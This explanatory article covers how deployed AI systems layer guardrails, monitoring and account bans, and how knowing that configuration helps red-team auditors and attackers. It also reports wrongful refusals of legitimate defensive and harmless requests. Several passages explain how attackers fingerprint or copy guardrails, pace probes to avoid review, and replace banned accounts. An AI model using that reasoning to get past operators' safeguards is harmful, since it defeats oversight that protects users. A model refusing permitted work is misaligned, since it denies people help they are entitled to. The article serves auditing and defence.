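# Red-team auditing of deployed AI systems: how knowing the safeguards helps attackers and auditors

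## The safeguards in a deployed AI system and how they are audited

A deployed AI system is an AI model that people can use through a product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, together with everything the operator has put around the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which results when a company connects that network to a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters for a particular use. One model can be part of many systems, whose risks can differ a good deal.

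A safeguard is any measure for preventing misuse of an AI system or harm from it, whether the developer trained it into the model or added it around the model. Many safeguards are guardrails, which are separate filters that check the main model's inputs or outputs. These filters are often small classifier models that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. A system's safeguard configuration consists of which safeguards it runs, where in the system they operate, what they cover and how the operator has set them. Knowing the configuration helps both auditors who test safeguards and attackers who want to avoid them, so developers have to decide how much of it to reveal, and to whom.

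### Following one request through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose chatbot to write an email that impersonates a bank and collects customers' passwords. In a typical product, an input guardrail first checks the user's message, in some systems along with earlier parts of the conversation, and labels it, usually as just safe or unsafe. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the chatbot immediately refuses a request labeled unsafe and the main model never processes it. The input guardrail has to classify the request alone, since no answer exists yet, and a bank that trains its staff to spot fraud might send almost the same words.

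If the request passes, the model receives it along with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. The system prompt changes what the model is likely to do, for instance by telling it to answer only questions about the operator's products. Developers train models to rank these instructions above the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, reports that the model scored 99.99% on the company's own tests of attempts to override such higher-ranking instructions. The system prompt can also change during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the prompt that steer the reply. A guardrail can therefore affect the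 reply without causing a refusal.

The model then either writes the email or declines. It learns to decline through training. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists several training methods, including further training on examples of refusals and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. The Forum considers it an open question how reliable these methods are. The model has more context than the input guardrail had, because it reads the system prompt and the conversation together. Its threshold for declining can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more conservative boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, so two people can send the same words to the same model and get different answers.

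If the model complies, an output guardrail checks the finished email before the user sees it and can withhold it. Yang and colleagues explain that operators filter outputs because a request can look harmless to both the input guardrail and the model and still lead to a harmful response. The output guardrail can evaluate the email itself rather than only a description of it. Some systems also monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. For GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which look for signs of cyber abuse in that activity.

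If the email reaches the user anyway, the operator can still find it later through monitoring systems, which analyse many conversations together and detect patterns that no single message reveals. Forty fake emails for forty banks look like a campaign, even if any one of them might be a writing exercise. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material) among the tools that flag accounts and conversations for assessment.

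The last safeguard is account enforcement, in which the operator reviews an account's history and decides whether to warn its owner or close it. Anthropic reserves termination for severe cases and also runs defences against fraudulent sign-ups, without which a banned user could return under another name. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, calls such measures access safeguards because they keep a person away from the system entirely. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes them from system safeguards, which apply to people who already have access, and maintenance safeguards, which keep all the others effective as new attacks appear.

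The person who asked for the email may see the same short apology whichever real-time layer blocked the request. In the arrangement Yang and colleagues draw, the input guardrail, the model and the output guardrail can each refuse, and every refusal reaches the user as the chatbot's reply. Operators also have ordinary reasons to use one stock message, since most customers don't care which component blocked a request. Attribution, which means working out which safeguard caused a refusal or let a harmful request through, is therefore difficult for someone who sees only the chatbot's replies.

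A refusal does not prove that the request was harmful. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorised actions by the model pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API ends.

### Testing the model and testing the product

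Testers can send requests directly to the model, with the guardrails and account checks switched off, or through the deployed product, with every safeguard a customer would meet. Published safety figures often come from tests of the model alone. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (a jailbreak is an input crafted to get around a model's refusals). OpenAI notes in its system card that these tests leave out the production safeguards and so measure only one layer, the model's trained refusal. The share of attacks that fail against the deployed product could be higher or lower than 91.5%, depending on the other layers and on how many attempts an attacker makes.

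An example with invented numbers shows how much tests of separate components can differ from a test of the whole product. Testers send 1,000 harmful requests. The model alone refuses 90% of them and answers 100. In the product, an input guardrail blocks 800 before they reach the model. If the model refuses 90% of the remaining 200, it answers 20, and an output guardrail that catches half of all harmful answers lets 10 reach the user. This calculation assumes that the requests that get past the input guardrail are no harder for the model to refuse than the rest. Suppose instead that all 100 requests the model answers are among those 200. The output guardrail then receives 100 harmful answers and lets 50 through, five times as many as before, although each component's score on the full set is unchanged. Testers who have only the separate scores cannot tell which case applies.

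*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means reaching a wrong conclusion by treating a part, such as one component in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the whole. Tests of individual parts can still show which component needs repair, and a test without any safeguards shows what the model could do if all of them failed. The AI Security Institute accepts evidence from red-teaming both individual components and all the safeguards combined.

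The safeguards that testers can examine depend on when they test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares four versions that a developer might give testers: a model before release without safeguards, one with partial safeguards such as trained refusals, one with safeguards at both model and system level, and the released product. According to the paper, only the released product fully represents what customers use, because versions from before release may lack the enforcement, detection and response that operate around a live service. However, testers can't examine the released product until the public is already using it.

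### Red teams and audits

A red team is a group that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Its members may work for the developer or come from outside, and they may write their attacks by hand or use other AI models to generate them. A red team usually succeeds when it finds a weakness that the developer then fixes. Ahmad and colleagues describe an early case involving OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Red teamers found a class of inputs that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system.

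In an audit, someone who can report independently assesses a system against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An auditor may commission a red team or use red-team results as evidence. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise treats red-teaming as part of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

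Red-teaming and auditing can reach different conclusions about the same system. A red team that finds nothing in two weeks may have lacked time or skill, so its result does not establish that the operator's claims are true. An audit can also find faults in a system that no one has managed to break. For example, if an operator claims to review every flagged account within a day, an auditor can check that claim against the review records, while prompting the system would not settle it.

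An audit also needs criteria, so somebody has to write down what the safeguards should achieve. The AI Security Institute suggests deriving these requirements from the developer's existing policies. For example, if a policy forbids users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. Preferably, the requirement also states which attackers the developer has in mind. The developer then describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they suffice, plans regular reassessment and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The Institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

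People use these terms more loosely than these definitions imply. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "audit" to mean a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific criteria. They observed that, as of January 2024, the field had no widely adopted norms for conducting audits. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that standards for work between companies and outside assessors were still at an early stage.

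### What a tester can see

What either a red team or an auditor can find out depends on their access, and three terms describe the main kinds.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. A tester with this access to the chatbot above would see the apology but could not study the input or output guardrail separately from the rest of the system.

A tester with white-box access can inspect the model or filter itself, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and internal scores. The tester could see from those scores how close the guardrail came to letting the bank email through.

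Outside-the-box access gives an auditor documents about the system, such as design notes, policies and internal test results. The auditor can use them to learn what the developer meant a guardrail to catch and how it performed in the developer's own tests.

Casper and colleagues introduced the last of these terms, and they argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives a tester some internal information. Authors draw the boundaries differently. Hurel and colleagues count development documentation as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues keep it separate. Keeping it separate is useful when describing access to safeguards, because a developer can hand over either a test report or the filter itself without the other.

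### Five levels of detail

Access describes how a tester learns about a system. The scale below describes how much a disclosure reveals about a safeguard, whoever receives it. Its five steps are existence, coverage, measured performance, identity and design, and operating settings. The scale is original to this reference. The examples concern the input guardrail of a customer-service bot at a furniture shop, and the bot, the shop and all the numbers are invented.

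| Level of detail | What the shop reveals about its input guardrail |
|---|---|
| Existence | The bot has a filter on incoming messages. |
| Coverage | The filter looks for threats, refund fraud and requests for other customers' data. It reads text but does not check photographs. |
| Measured performance | In the latest test it stopped 94 of 100 fraudulent requests and wrongly stopped 2 of 100 ordinary ones. |
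| Identity and design | It is a retrained version of a named open-source classifier, and it judges each message separately. |
| Operating settings | It blocks any message that scores above 0.80, and three blocks in a day send the account to a member of staff. |

The scale applies to one safeguard at a time. A company can publish the measured performance of its model's trained refusal while disclosing only that it monitors accounts. The steps down the table also do not all add the same amount of risk. For this shop, the remark about photographs under coverage might help a fraudster more than the name of the classifier would. Disclosure can also vary by recipient. In its guidance, the AI Security Institute does not expect a developer to share all commercially sensitive details with every party involved.

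### The dual-use problem

Information about a safeguard can help both auditors and attackers. If the furniture shop reveals that its filter does not check photographs, an auditor and a fraudster both know to try photographs first. Casper and colleagues stress the benefit to auditors, who can use information from inside the company to design tests aimed at likely weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues call the general tension the transparency-security trade-off. They note that developers may publish less about their systems so that criminals and hostile states cannot use the information to break the safeguards, and that some already withhold details of how they expect people to misuse AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An auditor needs more information than an attacker, however, because an attacker can stop after finding one workable gap, while an auditor who wants to vouch for the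 system must also examine the places where it holds.

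## What an attacker gains from knowing the safeguards

Every failed attempt to get past a safeguard takes an attacker time or money, or risks a ban. An attacker who knows the safeguard configuration wastes less effort on attempts that could never have worked. If the system uses a guardrail that anyone can download, the attacker can also rehearse against a private copy. Because fewer failed attempts reach the live system, the attacker raises fewer alarms.

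An attacker who misidentifies the safeguard blocking a request can waste effort on the wrong kind of attack. Suppose an input guardrail blocks every version of the request for a fake bank email. An attacker who thinks the model is declining might spend days trying to overcome its training, although the model never receives any of the attempts. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, note that the techniques for getting past a guardrail can differ substantially from those for getting past a model's own training.

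Attackers can rehearse privately because many guardrails are open, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker who has identified such a guardrail can treat it as a white-box component, and they cite earlier work in which attacks designed for a particular guardrail outperformed black-box ones. They also report that one open guardrail, LlamaGuard3, had 335,571 downloads in March 2025 from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Most of these downloads were presumably by ordinary developers, so an attacker's would not stand out.

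### Which gain appears at which level of detail

If the invented furniture shop reveals only that it has an input guardrail, a fraudster saves a little effort, because they know that a refusal may come from the guardrail rather than the model. Most fraudsters would have assumed there was a filter anyway. Learning that a safeguard is missing would help them more. If the shop revealed that nobody monitors accounts, a fraudster would know that they could fail as often as necessary without consequences.

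Knowing what a safeguard covers can save an attacker far more effort. A fraudster who reads that the filter does not check photographs can drop every plan that depends on getting text past it. At this level of knowledge, the attacker also begins to set off fewer alarms, since a filter doesn't flag material it doesn't examine. How much the fraudster gains depends on whether the description reveals a gap. If the shop could truthfully say that its filter checks text, photographs and attachments, the description would reveal no obvious way in.

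Knowing how well a filter performs mostly helps an attacker decide whether to try it. The shop's filter stopped 94 of 100 fraudulent requests. If the misses were pure chance, a fraudster could expect to get through after about 17 tries. Against a filter that stopped 99 of 100, it would take about 100 tries, and the fraudster might pick another shop. Misses are unlikely to be pure chance, though, and the overall rate doesn't show which kinds of request got through. If the shop also reported that it stopped 99% of refund scams but only 70% of requests for other customers' data, a fraudster would know to concentrate on the data requests, much as with the remark about photographs.

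A fraudster can rehearse attacks privately only once the shop discloses the guardrail's identity and design. The shop uses a retrained version of an open classifier, so the fraudster's copy would differ somewhat from the deployed filter, and some attempts that worked in rehearsal would fail against the bot. Even so, most failures would happen on the fraudster's own computer, where the shop can't see them, so the shop would get far fewer alarms. Knowing the name of a proprietary guardrail helps the fraudster less because outsiders can't download a copy, although the fraudster might be able to buy access to the same product from its vendor.

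Knowing the shop's threshold of 0.80 is of little use to a fraudster who cannot see the filter's scores. With a copy of the filter, the fraudster could use the threshold to check in advance whether an attempt is likely to pass. The shop's other setting sends an account to a member of staff after three blocks in a day. Knowing this helps even without a copy of the filter, because the fraudster can avoid the review by stopping after two blocks each day. This replaces the risk of discovery through that review with a predictable delay, since 200 failed attempts would take 100 days.

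### The odds of a ban

The benefit to an attacker of triggering fewer alarms depends on how the operator responds to them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each flagged attempt carries a 1% chance that the operator bans the account, regardless of what happened before. The attacker then still has the account after n flagged attempts with probability 0.99^n.

If each flag carries a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker who knows little about the safeguards and needs 200 flagged attempts has a 0.99^200, or about 13%, chance of avoiding a ban. If knowing the configuration cuts the number to 20, the chance rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%. The informed attacker is about six times as likely to finish, although the safeguards are no weaker. Stricter enforcement widens the difference. With a 5% chance of a ban per flag, the informed attacker's chance of finishing is 36% and the uninformed attacker's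 is about 1 in 28,500.

Actual enforcement depends less on chance. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning, and if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it cuts off access. Under a rule of this kind, an attacker can draw some flags before losing the account. If an operator closes every account at its thirtieth flag, for example, an attacker who needs 20 flagged attempts always finishes on one account, while an attacker who needs 200 has to use seven. OpenAI describes its rule but doesn't give the number of requests that triggers a warning, so an attacker can't plan to stay just below it.

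### When banned users can come back

The 13% and 82% are the attacker's chances of finishing on a single account. If the attacker can open a new account after each ban and continue, the price of a new account matters more than the chance of losing the old one. The table extends the example with a 1% chance of a ban per flag and two invented prices for a new account.

| Flagged attempts needed | Chance of finishing on one account | Average number of bans | Average spending at $0.30 per new account | Average spending at $50 per new account |
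|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | $0.06 | $10 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | $0.15 | $25 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | $0.30 | $50 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | $0.60 | $100 |

Cutting the flagged attempts from 200 to 20 saves the attacker 54 cents on average if each account costs 30 cents, and $90 if each costs $50. At the lower price, bans hardly deter anyone.

The lower price is realistic for phone verification, which is one part of the job. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) covers a study in the journal Science on services that supply throwaway phone numbers for verification codes, typically for less than 30 US cents each. The study concerns online platforms in general, and an AI company may also ask for a payment card or an identity document. Such requirements can raise the price. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, reports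 that verifying a fake account costs almost as little for the US and UK as for Russia, but that prices are high in Japan and Australia because of SIM costs and photo ID rules.

Anthropic has begun checking identity documents itself. It asks for a government-issued ID and a selfie and does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that the company requires this only for "certain capabilities".

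Some large operations already expect to lose accounts to bans and plan to replace them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models by training other models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. According to Anthropic, three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this, with help from services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. The laboratories were well funded, so these figures are weak evidence of what a lone fraudster could manage, though a lone fraudster may be able to buy from resellers too. Okta, which sells identity-management software, describes a grey market that offers access to AI models at 70–90% below subscription prices, and says fraudulent registration is one reason the market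 thrives.

An attacker can also use the model through a product that someone else has built on it. OpenAI recommends that developers attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can block one person instead of the developer's whole organisation. It says these blocks are effective only if developers have controls to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The effectiveness of OpenAI's block may therefore depend on a small company's sign-up controls.

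Even when new accounts are nearly free, an attacker still benefits from raising 20 alarms instead of 200, because the operator gets less evidence. An operator that keeps records of flagged attempts can study them and improve its filters whether or not the attacker comes back. Anthropic also looks for coordinated activity across many accounts, and it detected one of the three distillation campaigns while the campaign was still running.

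### What systems reveal by design

Disclosure adds to these gains only where attackers could not easily have learned the same facts another way. Operators already routinely reveal a good deal about their safeguards, mainly because developers who build products on a model need to know why a request failed.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the response is marked as a refusal and usually includes the policy area, such as cyber harm or biological harm. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifier refusals, failed input checks and the model's own refusals each arrive in a different format. Developers, and any attacker who opens a developer account, can therefore see much of what someone who gets only a chatbot's stock apology has to guess about what caused a refusal.

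Anthropic also publishes the coverage of some classifiers. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for ordinary users, lists what the safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are meant to catch, including offensive hacking techniques, a large share of biology questions with both good and bad uses, distillation attempts, and some work on building frontier language models. The page also explains that the checks examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. On the five-step scale, the page discloses existence and coverage but not thresholds.

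Microsoft returns more detailed results to developers who use models through its cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the response can include a severity level (safe, low, medium or high) for each of four kinds of harmful content, whether the filter blocked the text, and whether it detected an attack. A code sample on the same page includes a note that the filter is set to block content at medium or high severity and let low severity through. Developers can withhold these results from people using the finished product.

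OpenAI gives coarser feedback. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes one error code for requests that its cyber safeguards stop and mentions thresholds without stating them. OpenAI's safety alerts to developers include the type of problem and a "customer-safe" description derived from that type. The developer learns roughly what went wrong but gets no score to compare across attempts.

Operators can also charge for the information a refusal reveals. Anthropic bills customers for some refusals even when they receive no output, and says it does this to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. The charge applies to refusals over biology, the development of competing models and the extraction of the model's reasoning, categories where Anthropic measures few false positives. A refusal over cyber harm is free if it comes before any output. The charge is the normal price of a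 request, so it will matter much more to someone who sends a hundred thousand probes than to someone who sends ten.

Customers sometimes push operators into revealing a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, after criticism from AI researchers, had agreed to disclose when Fable 5's safeguard against work on frontier language models was triggered. Anthropic would now openly send flagged requests to an older model and give developers a reason for each refusal.

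### Leaked prompts and customer lists

System prompts often become public as well. Some operators publish theirs, and users extract others and collect them online. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, links to several such collections in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. It expects attackers to work out many of the prompt's restrictions anyway, by using the application and observing the results.

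OWASP also argues that the leak itself is not the main danger. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the prompt enforces that limit, a customer who gets the model to ignore its instructions can exceed it, even without reading the prompt. OWASP recommends enforcing critical controls in a separate system that applies fixed rules. Customers who read a leaked prompt would then learn the limit, but this wouldn't help them exceed it. The advice is close to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

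Operators can follow the guidance without publishing every setting. The main model can leak its system prompt in its replies because the prompt is part of its input, but it cannot leak a separate filter's threshold this way because it never receives that threshold.

Other companies can reveal a safeguard too. When a vendor lists its customers on its website, it reveals that each of them probably uses its guardrail, even if the customers have said nothing. The furniture shop's logo on a vendor's page could reveal that the shop has a filter and perhaps which one. It would not show the filter's version or settings.

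### What outsiders can learn by testing

Researchers have measured how much people with only black-box access can find out about a system's guardrails. Yang and colleagues identified four open guardrails with an accuracy of 1.00 in test systems they had assembled themselves, but they did not cover rule-based filters or fully proprietary guardrails, which they call a harder problem. Hackett and Garraghan, who work with the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, report 100% accuracy in detecting whether a guardrail was present. The tests covered 162 system configurations, according to *Behind the Refusal* (2026), Mindgard's summary of the study. Mindgard sells guardrail testing, including a product called GuardBuster, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

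Attackers can also partly learn how proprietary filters behave. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), a preprint, reports approximating the filter behaviour of three commercial systems, with an extraction rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in API charges. An approximation can still be wrong about borderline requests, which are the ones an attacker most needs to predict.

If an operator runs an open guardrail unchanged, declining to name it therefore does little to keep it secret, especially since Yang and colleagues have published their method. Account rules are probably harder to learn by experiment. Someone who wants to know how many flags lead to a ban has to collect flags until they are banned, and then needs another account to check the answer.

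### What secrecy still buys

Secrecy makes an attack take more time and resources, but how much more depends on what the operator hides. Hiding that a filter exists achieves almost nothing when attackers assume there is one anyway. Hiding a gap in coverage helps only if the gap is hard to find, and a fraudster could discover the furniture shop's gap by sending one photograph. If the operator hides the name of an open guardrail, an attacker has to do some testing.

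Secrecy is most useful for the settings of a proprietary safeguard. An attacker can't download a copy, so they have to learn the settings from the live system, where each attempt may cost money and raise a flag. The $85 in the preprint covers API charges but not any accounts an attacker might lose. Operators can also change their settings. OpenAI says it is still calibrating its cybersecurity checks, and Anthropic updated the biology classifier for its Fable models on August 6, 2026.

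Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator changes a threshold every 30 days and an attacker needs 10 days to work it out. The attacker can then use that knowledge for the remaining 20 days. If the operator published each new threshold, the attacker could use it for all 30 days. If working it out took 40 days, the threshold would always change before the attacker finished.

These delays hinder attackers with few resources the most. Someone working alone may give up after losing a few accounts. An organisation that can run 20,000 accounts at once can keep testing after every change, so an operator that expects such attackers should assume they will learn its settings.

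## What an auditor gains from knowing the safeguards

An auditor could work out a system's safeguards by experiment, as a determined attacker does, but would spend much of the audit rediscovering facts the developer could have supplied on the first day. The auditor also needs to know which safeguard stopped each test request in order to judge how much protection the system offers and whether that protection would survive a change.

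### Crediting the right safeguard

In the first version of their guardrail-identification paper, in February 2025, Yang and colleagues argued that identifying the guardrail would help red teams credit the right defence. The abstract and introduction of the July 2026 version present identification as a way to design attacks on a particular guardrail, and the opening figure shows only the attacker's gain. Simple arithmetic supports the earlier argument, regardless of the later version's emphasis on attackers.

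Two hypothetical chatbots, A and B, each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests. In A, the input guardrail blocks 90 requests and the model refuses 8 of the 10 that reach it, or 80%. In B, the guardrail is broken and blocks nothing, so the model itself makes all 98 refusals. Another company then builds a product on each model and leaves out the guardrail. If A's model refuses 80% of all harmful requests, the product built on it answers 20 of 100, compared with 2 for the product built on B's model.

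The figure of 20 assumes that A's model would refuse the 90 requests that never reached it at the same rate as the 10 that did. The guardrail may have caught the most blatant requests, which the model would have refused anyway. The new product would refuse 98 of 100 requests, the same as B's, if the model refused all 90, but only 8 if it refused none of them. No test of the complete system can narrow this range. An auditor who knows that A has an input guardrail can ask the developer to switch it off and send the 90 requests to the model.

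Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested a real pair of systems much like A and B. They put two different guardrails in front of the same model and sent 100 harmful requests in a form that only one of the guardrails could read. The first system refused all 100, with 99 of the refusals coming from its guardrail. The second refused 91, with none coming from its guardrail. The difference mattered with a more compliant model, where attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 2% with the guardrail that could read the requests, and about 60% with guardrails that could not.

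In the same study, a guardrail's share of the refusals also depended on how evaluators set up the test. One guardrail produced 41–45% of the refusals when it received the same input as a deployed guardrail would. Its share rose to 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind each disguised attack, which no deployed guardrail would receive. An auditor who gets a developer's test report therefore needs to know what input the guardrail received as well as how many requests it blocked. The percentages are rough because each comparison used 100 prompts, but a second round of data collection gave nearly the same split.

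Whoever runs the system can count the model's own refusals and the provider's blocks separately with almost no extra work. The two counts cannot overlap because blocked requests never reach the model. Outsiders have to infer the split, a harder problem that Hackett and Garraghan worked on. Some evaluations of deployed systems already separate the two. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, does so across sixteen configurations.

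Even an exact count of the requests each safeguard blocked doesn't show how much harm each one prevents. The count for an input guardrail includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. To measure what the guardrail adds, an auditor has to run the same requests with and without it.

### How many tests a claim needs

Knowing the layers can also reduce the amount of testing needed, which matters when a developer claims that its safeguards almost never fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when p is small. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the safeguards never fail during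 testing, and about 47,000 if they fail once.

If an auditor knows that the system has two layers and can test each one separately, about 300 trials per layer would put each failure rate below 1%, provided neither layer fails in any trial. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate below 1 in 10,000, apparently with a fiftieth of the trials needed to show this by testing the whole system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind layered defences and notes that it requires the layers to fail independently.

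Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguard layers to estimate how often the whole system fails can give a badly wrong result if the layers don't fail independently. Suppose that each layer lets through 1% of harmful requests, but half of what passes the first layer also passes the second. The system then fails on 0.5% of harmful requests, which is fifty times the 0.01% calculated by multiplying the two rates.

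*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the general formula for how often two layers both fail on the same input. If the layers fail at rates p₁ and p₂, both fail at the rate p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The table applies it to two hypothetical layers that each fail 1% of the time.

| Correlation between failures | Rate at which both layers fail | Multiple of the independent rate |
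|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.49 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

A correlation of 0.01, which few tests could detect, is enough to double the failure rate.

Each layer's bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with only about 90% confidence (0.95 × 0.95). An auditor who wants 95% confidence in both needs about 370 trials of each layer. The bound on the product of the two rates is more certain. If the layers failed independently and the true joint rate were 1 in 10,000 or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 trials across both layers would be at most 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. The assumption of independence is therefore a much bigger risk than the number of trials, and testing each layer separately cannot check it.

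### Do safeguards fail together?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment that Knight and Leveson ran long before AI guardrails existed, in which different people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Guardrails that developers build from similar language models could share weaknesses in the same way.

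Chenglin Yang (2026; not the Yang who led the guardrail-identification paper) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for the checks that operators place on AI agents' actions. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, so about half of what passed one judge also passed the other, as in the invented example above. A set of fixed rules combined much better with a judge. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

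Using different kinds of safeguard therefore seems to help, but the study had no attacker who adapted to the checks. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of one set of actions from a domain they did not target. Some of the overlap between the judges' failures may also come from actions that are hard for any safeguard to judge. The cause would matter to a developer choosing a better judge, but it does not change the joint failure rate.

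An auditor can test for dependence by collecting requests that get past the first layer and sending only those to the second. If the first layer lets 1% through, finding 300 from scratch takes about 30,000 attempts, which removes much of the saving. But the developer may already have hundreds of them in its test records, and running a small guardrail thousands of times takes little compute. An auditor who knows the configuration can ask for the records or for a copy of the guardrail.

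Predictions from separate tests can also be wrong when nobody multiplies the results together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six layers one at a time and found that all six failed on 47% of the harmful tasks. When they attacked the six layers together, the attack succeeded on 57%. The separate tests underestimated the attack's success in every comparison with enough data to show a difference. However, the tests used Vicuna-7B, a small and old open model, and several of the layers blocked almost nothing, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

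Finally, these calculations apply only to the kind of requests the auditor tested. An attacker keeps searching for a request that works rather than picking requests at random. A system could fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 test requests and still be open to a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests. Auditors therefore need both large samples and red teams that search for failures.

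### Gaps between layers

Safeguards can each work as documented and still leave a gap between them. Suppose the furniture shop, whose input guardrail does not check photographs, also has an output guardrail that checks only for other customers' data. If a customer claims a refund with a photograph of a forged receipt, neither guardrail will catch the fraud, and only the model's own judgement can stop the refund. Both guardrails could still pass their own tests. An auditor who compares the two coverage lists can find the gap in a few minutes and test it first.

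Knowing what each layer covers also helps an auditor judge a proposed repair. In Yang's study of agent checks, an extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by about 20%. But any group of three judges would already have caught every action that the new rules caught, so adding the rules to such a group closed no gaps. An auditor who saw only the rule layer's score would have recorded an improvement in safety.

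### Tracing wrongful refusals

An operator can't fix wrongful refusals without knowing which layer is responsible. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional red teams. All the requests had a legitimate defensive purpose. The study sorts unhelpful replies by their wording, from flat denials to vague advice. This describes what the students experienced, but to help them, an operator would also need to know whether a guardrail or the model produced each reply.

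Suppose a chatbot for pharmacists refuses 10 of 100 harmless questions about doses, and the logs show that the input guardrail blocked 8 and the model declined 2. Retraining the model can restore at most 2 answers. Loosening the guardrail might restore fewer than 8, because the model would then receive those questions and might decline some itself.

Safeguards sometimes combine to block a harmless prompt that none of them would block alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts to a system with seven layers of safeguards. When they tested each layer separately, at least one layer caused a refusal for 60 of the prompts. With all seven running, the system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. They explain that two of the layers change the model's instructions or its input, which alters what the model writes and what other layers examine. In such cases, the auditor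 has to start with the complete system and remove layers until the refusals stop.

Testing the same system's layers separately also underestimated wrongful refusals. A developer that adds a layer because it looks harmless on its own may still get complaints from customers about the product.

### Checking what is running

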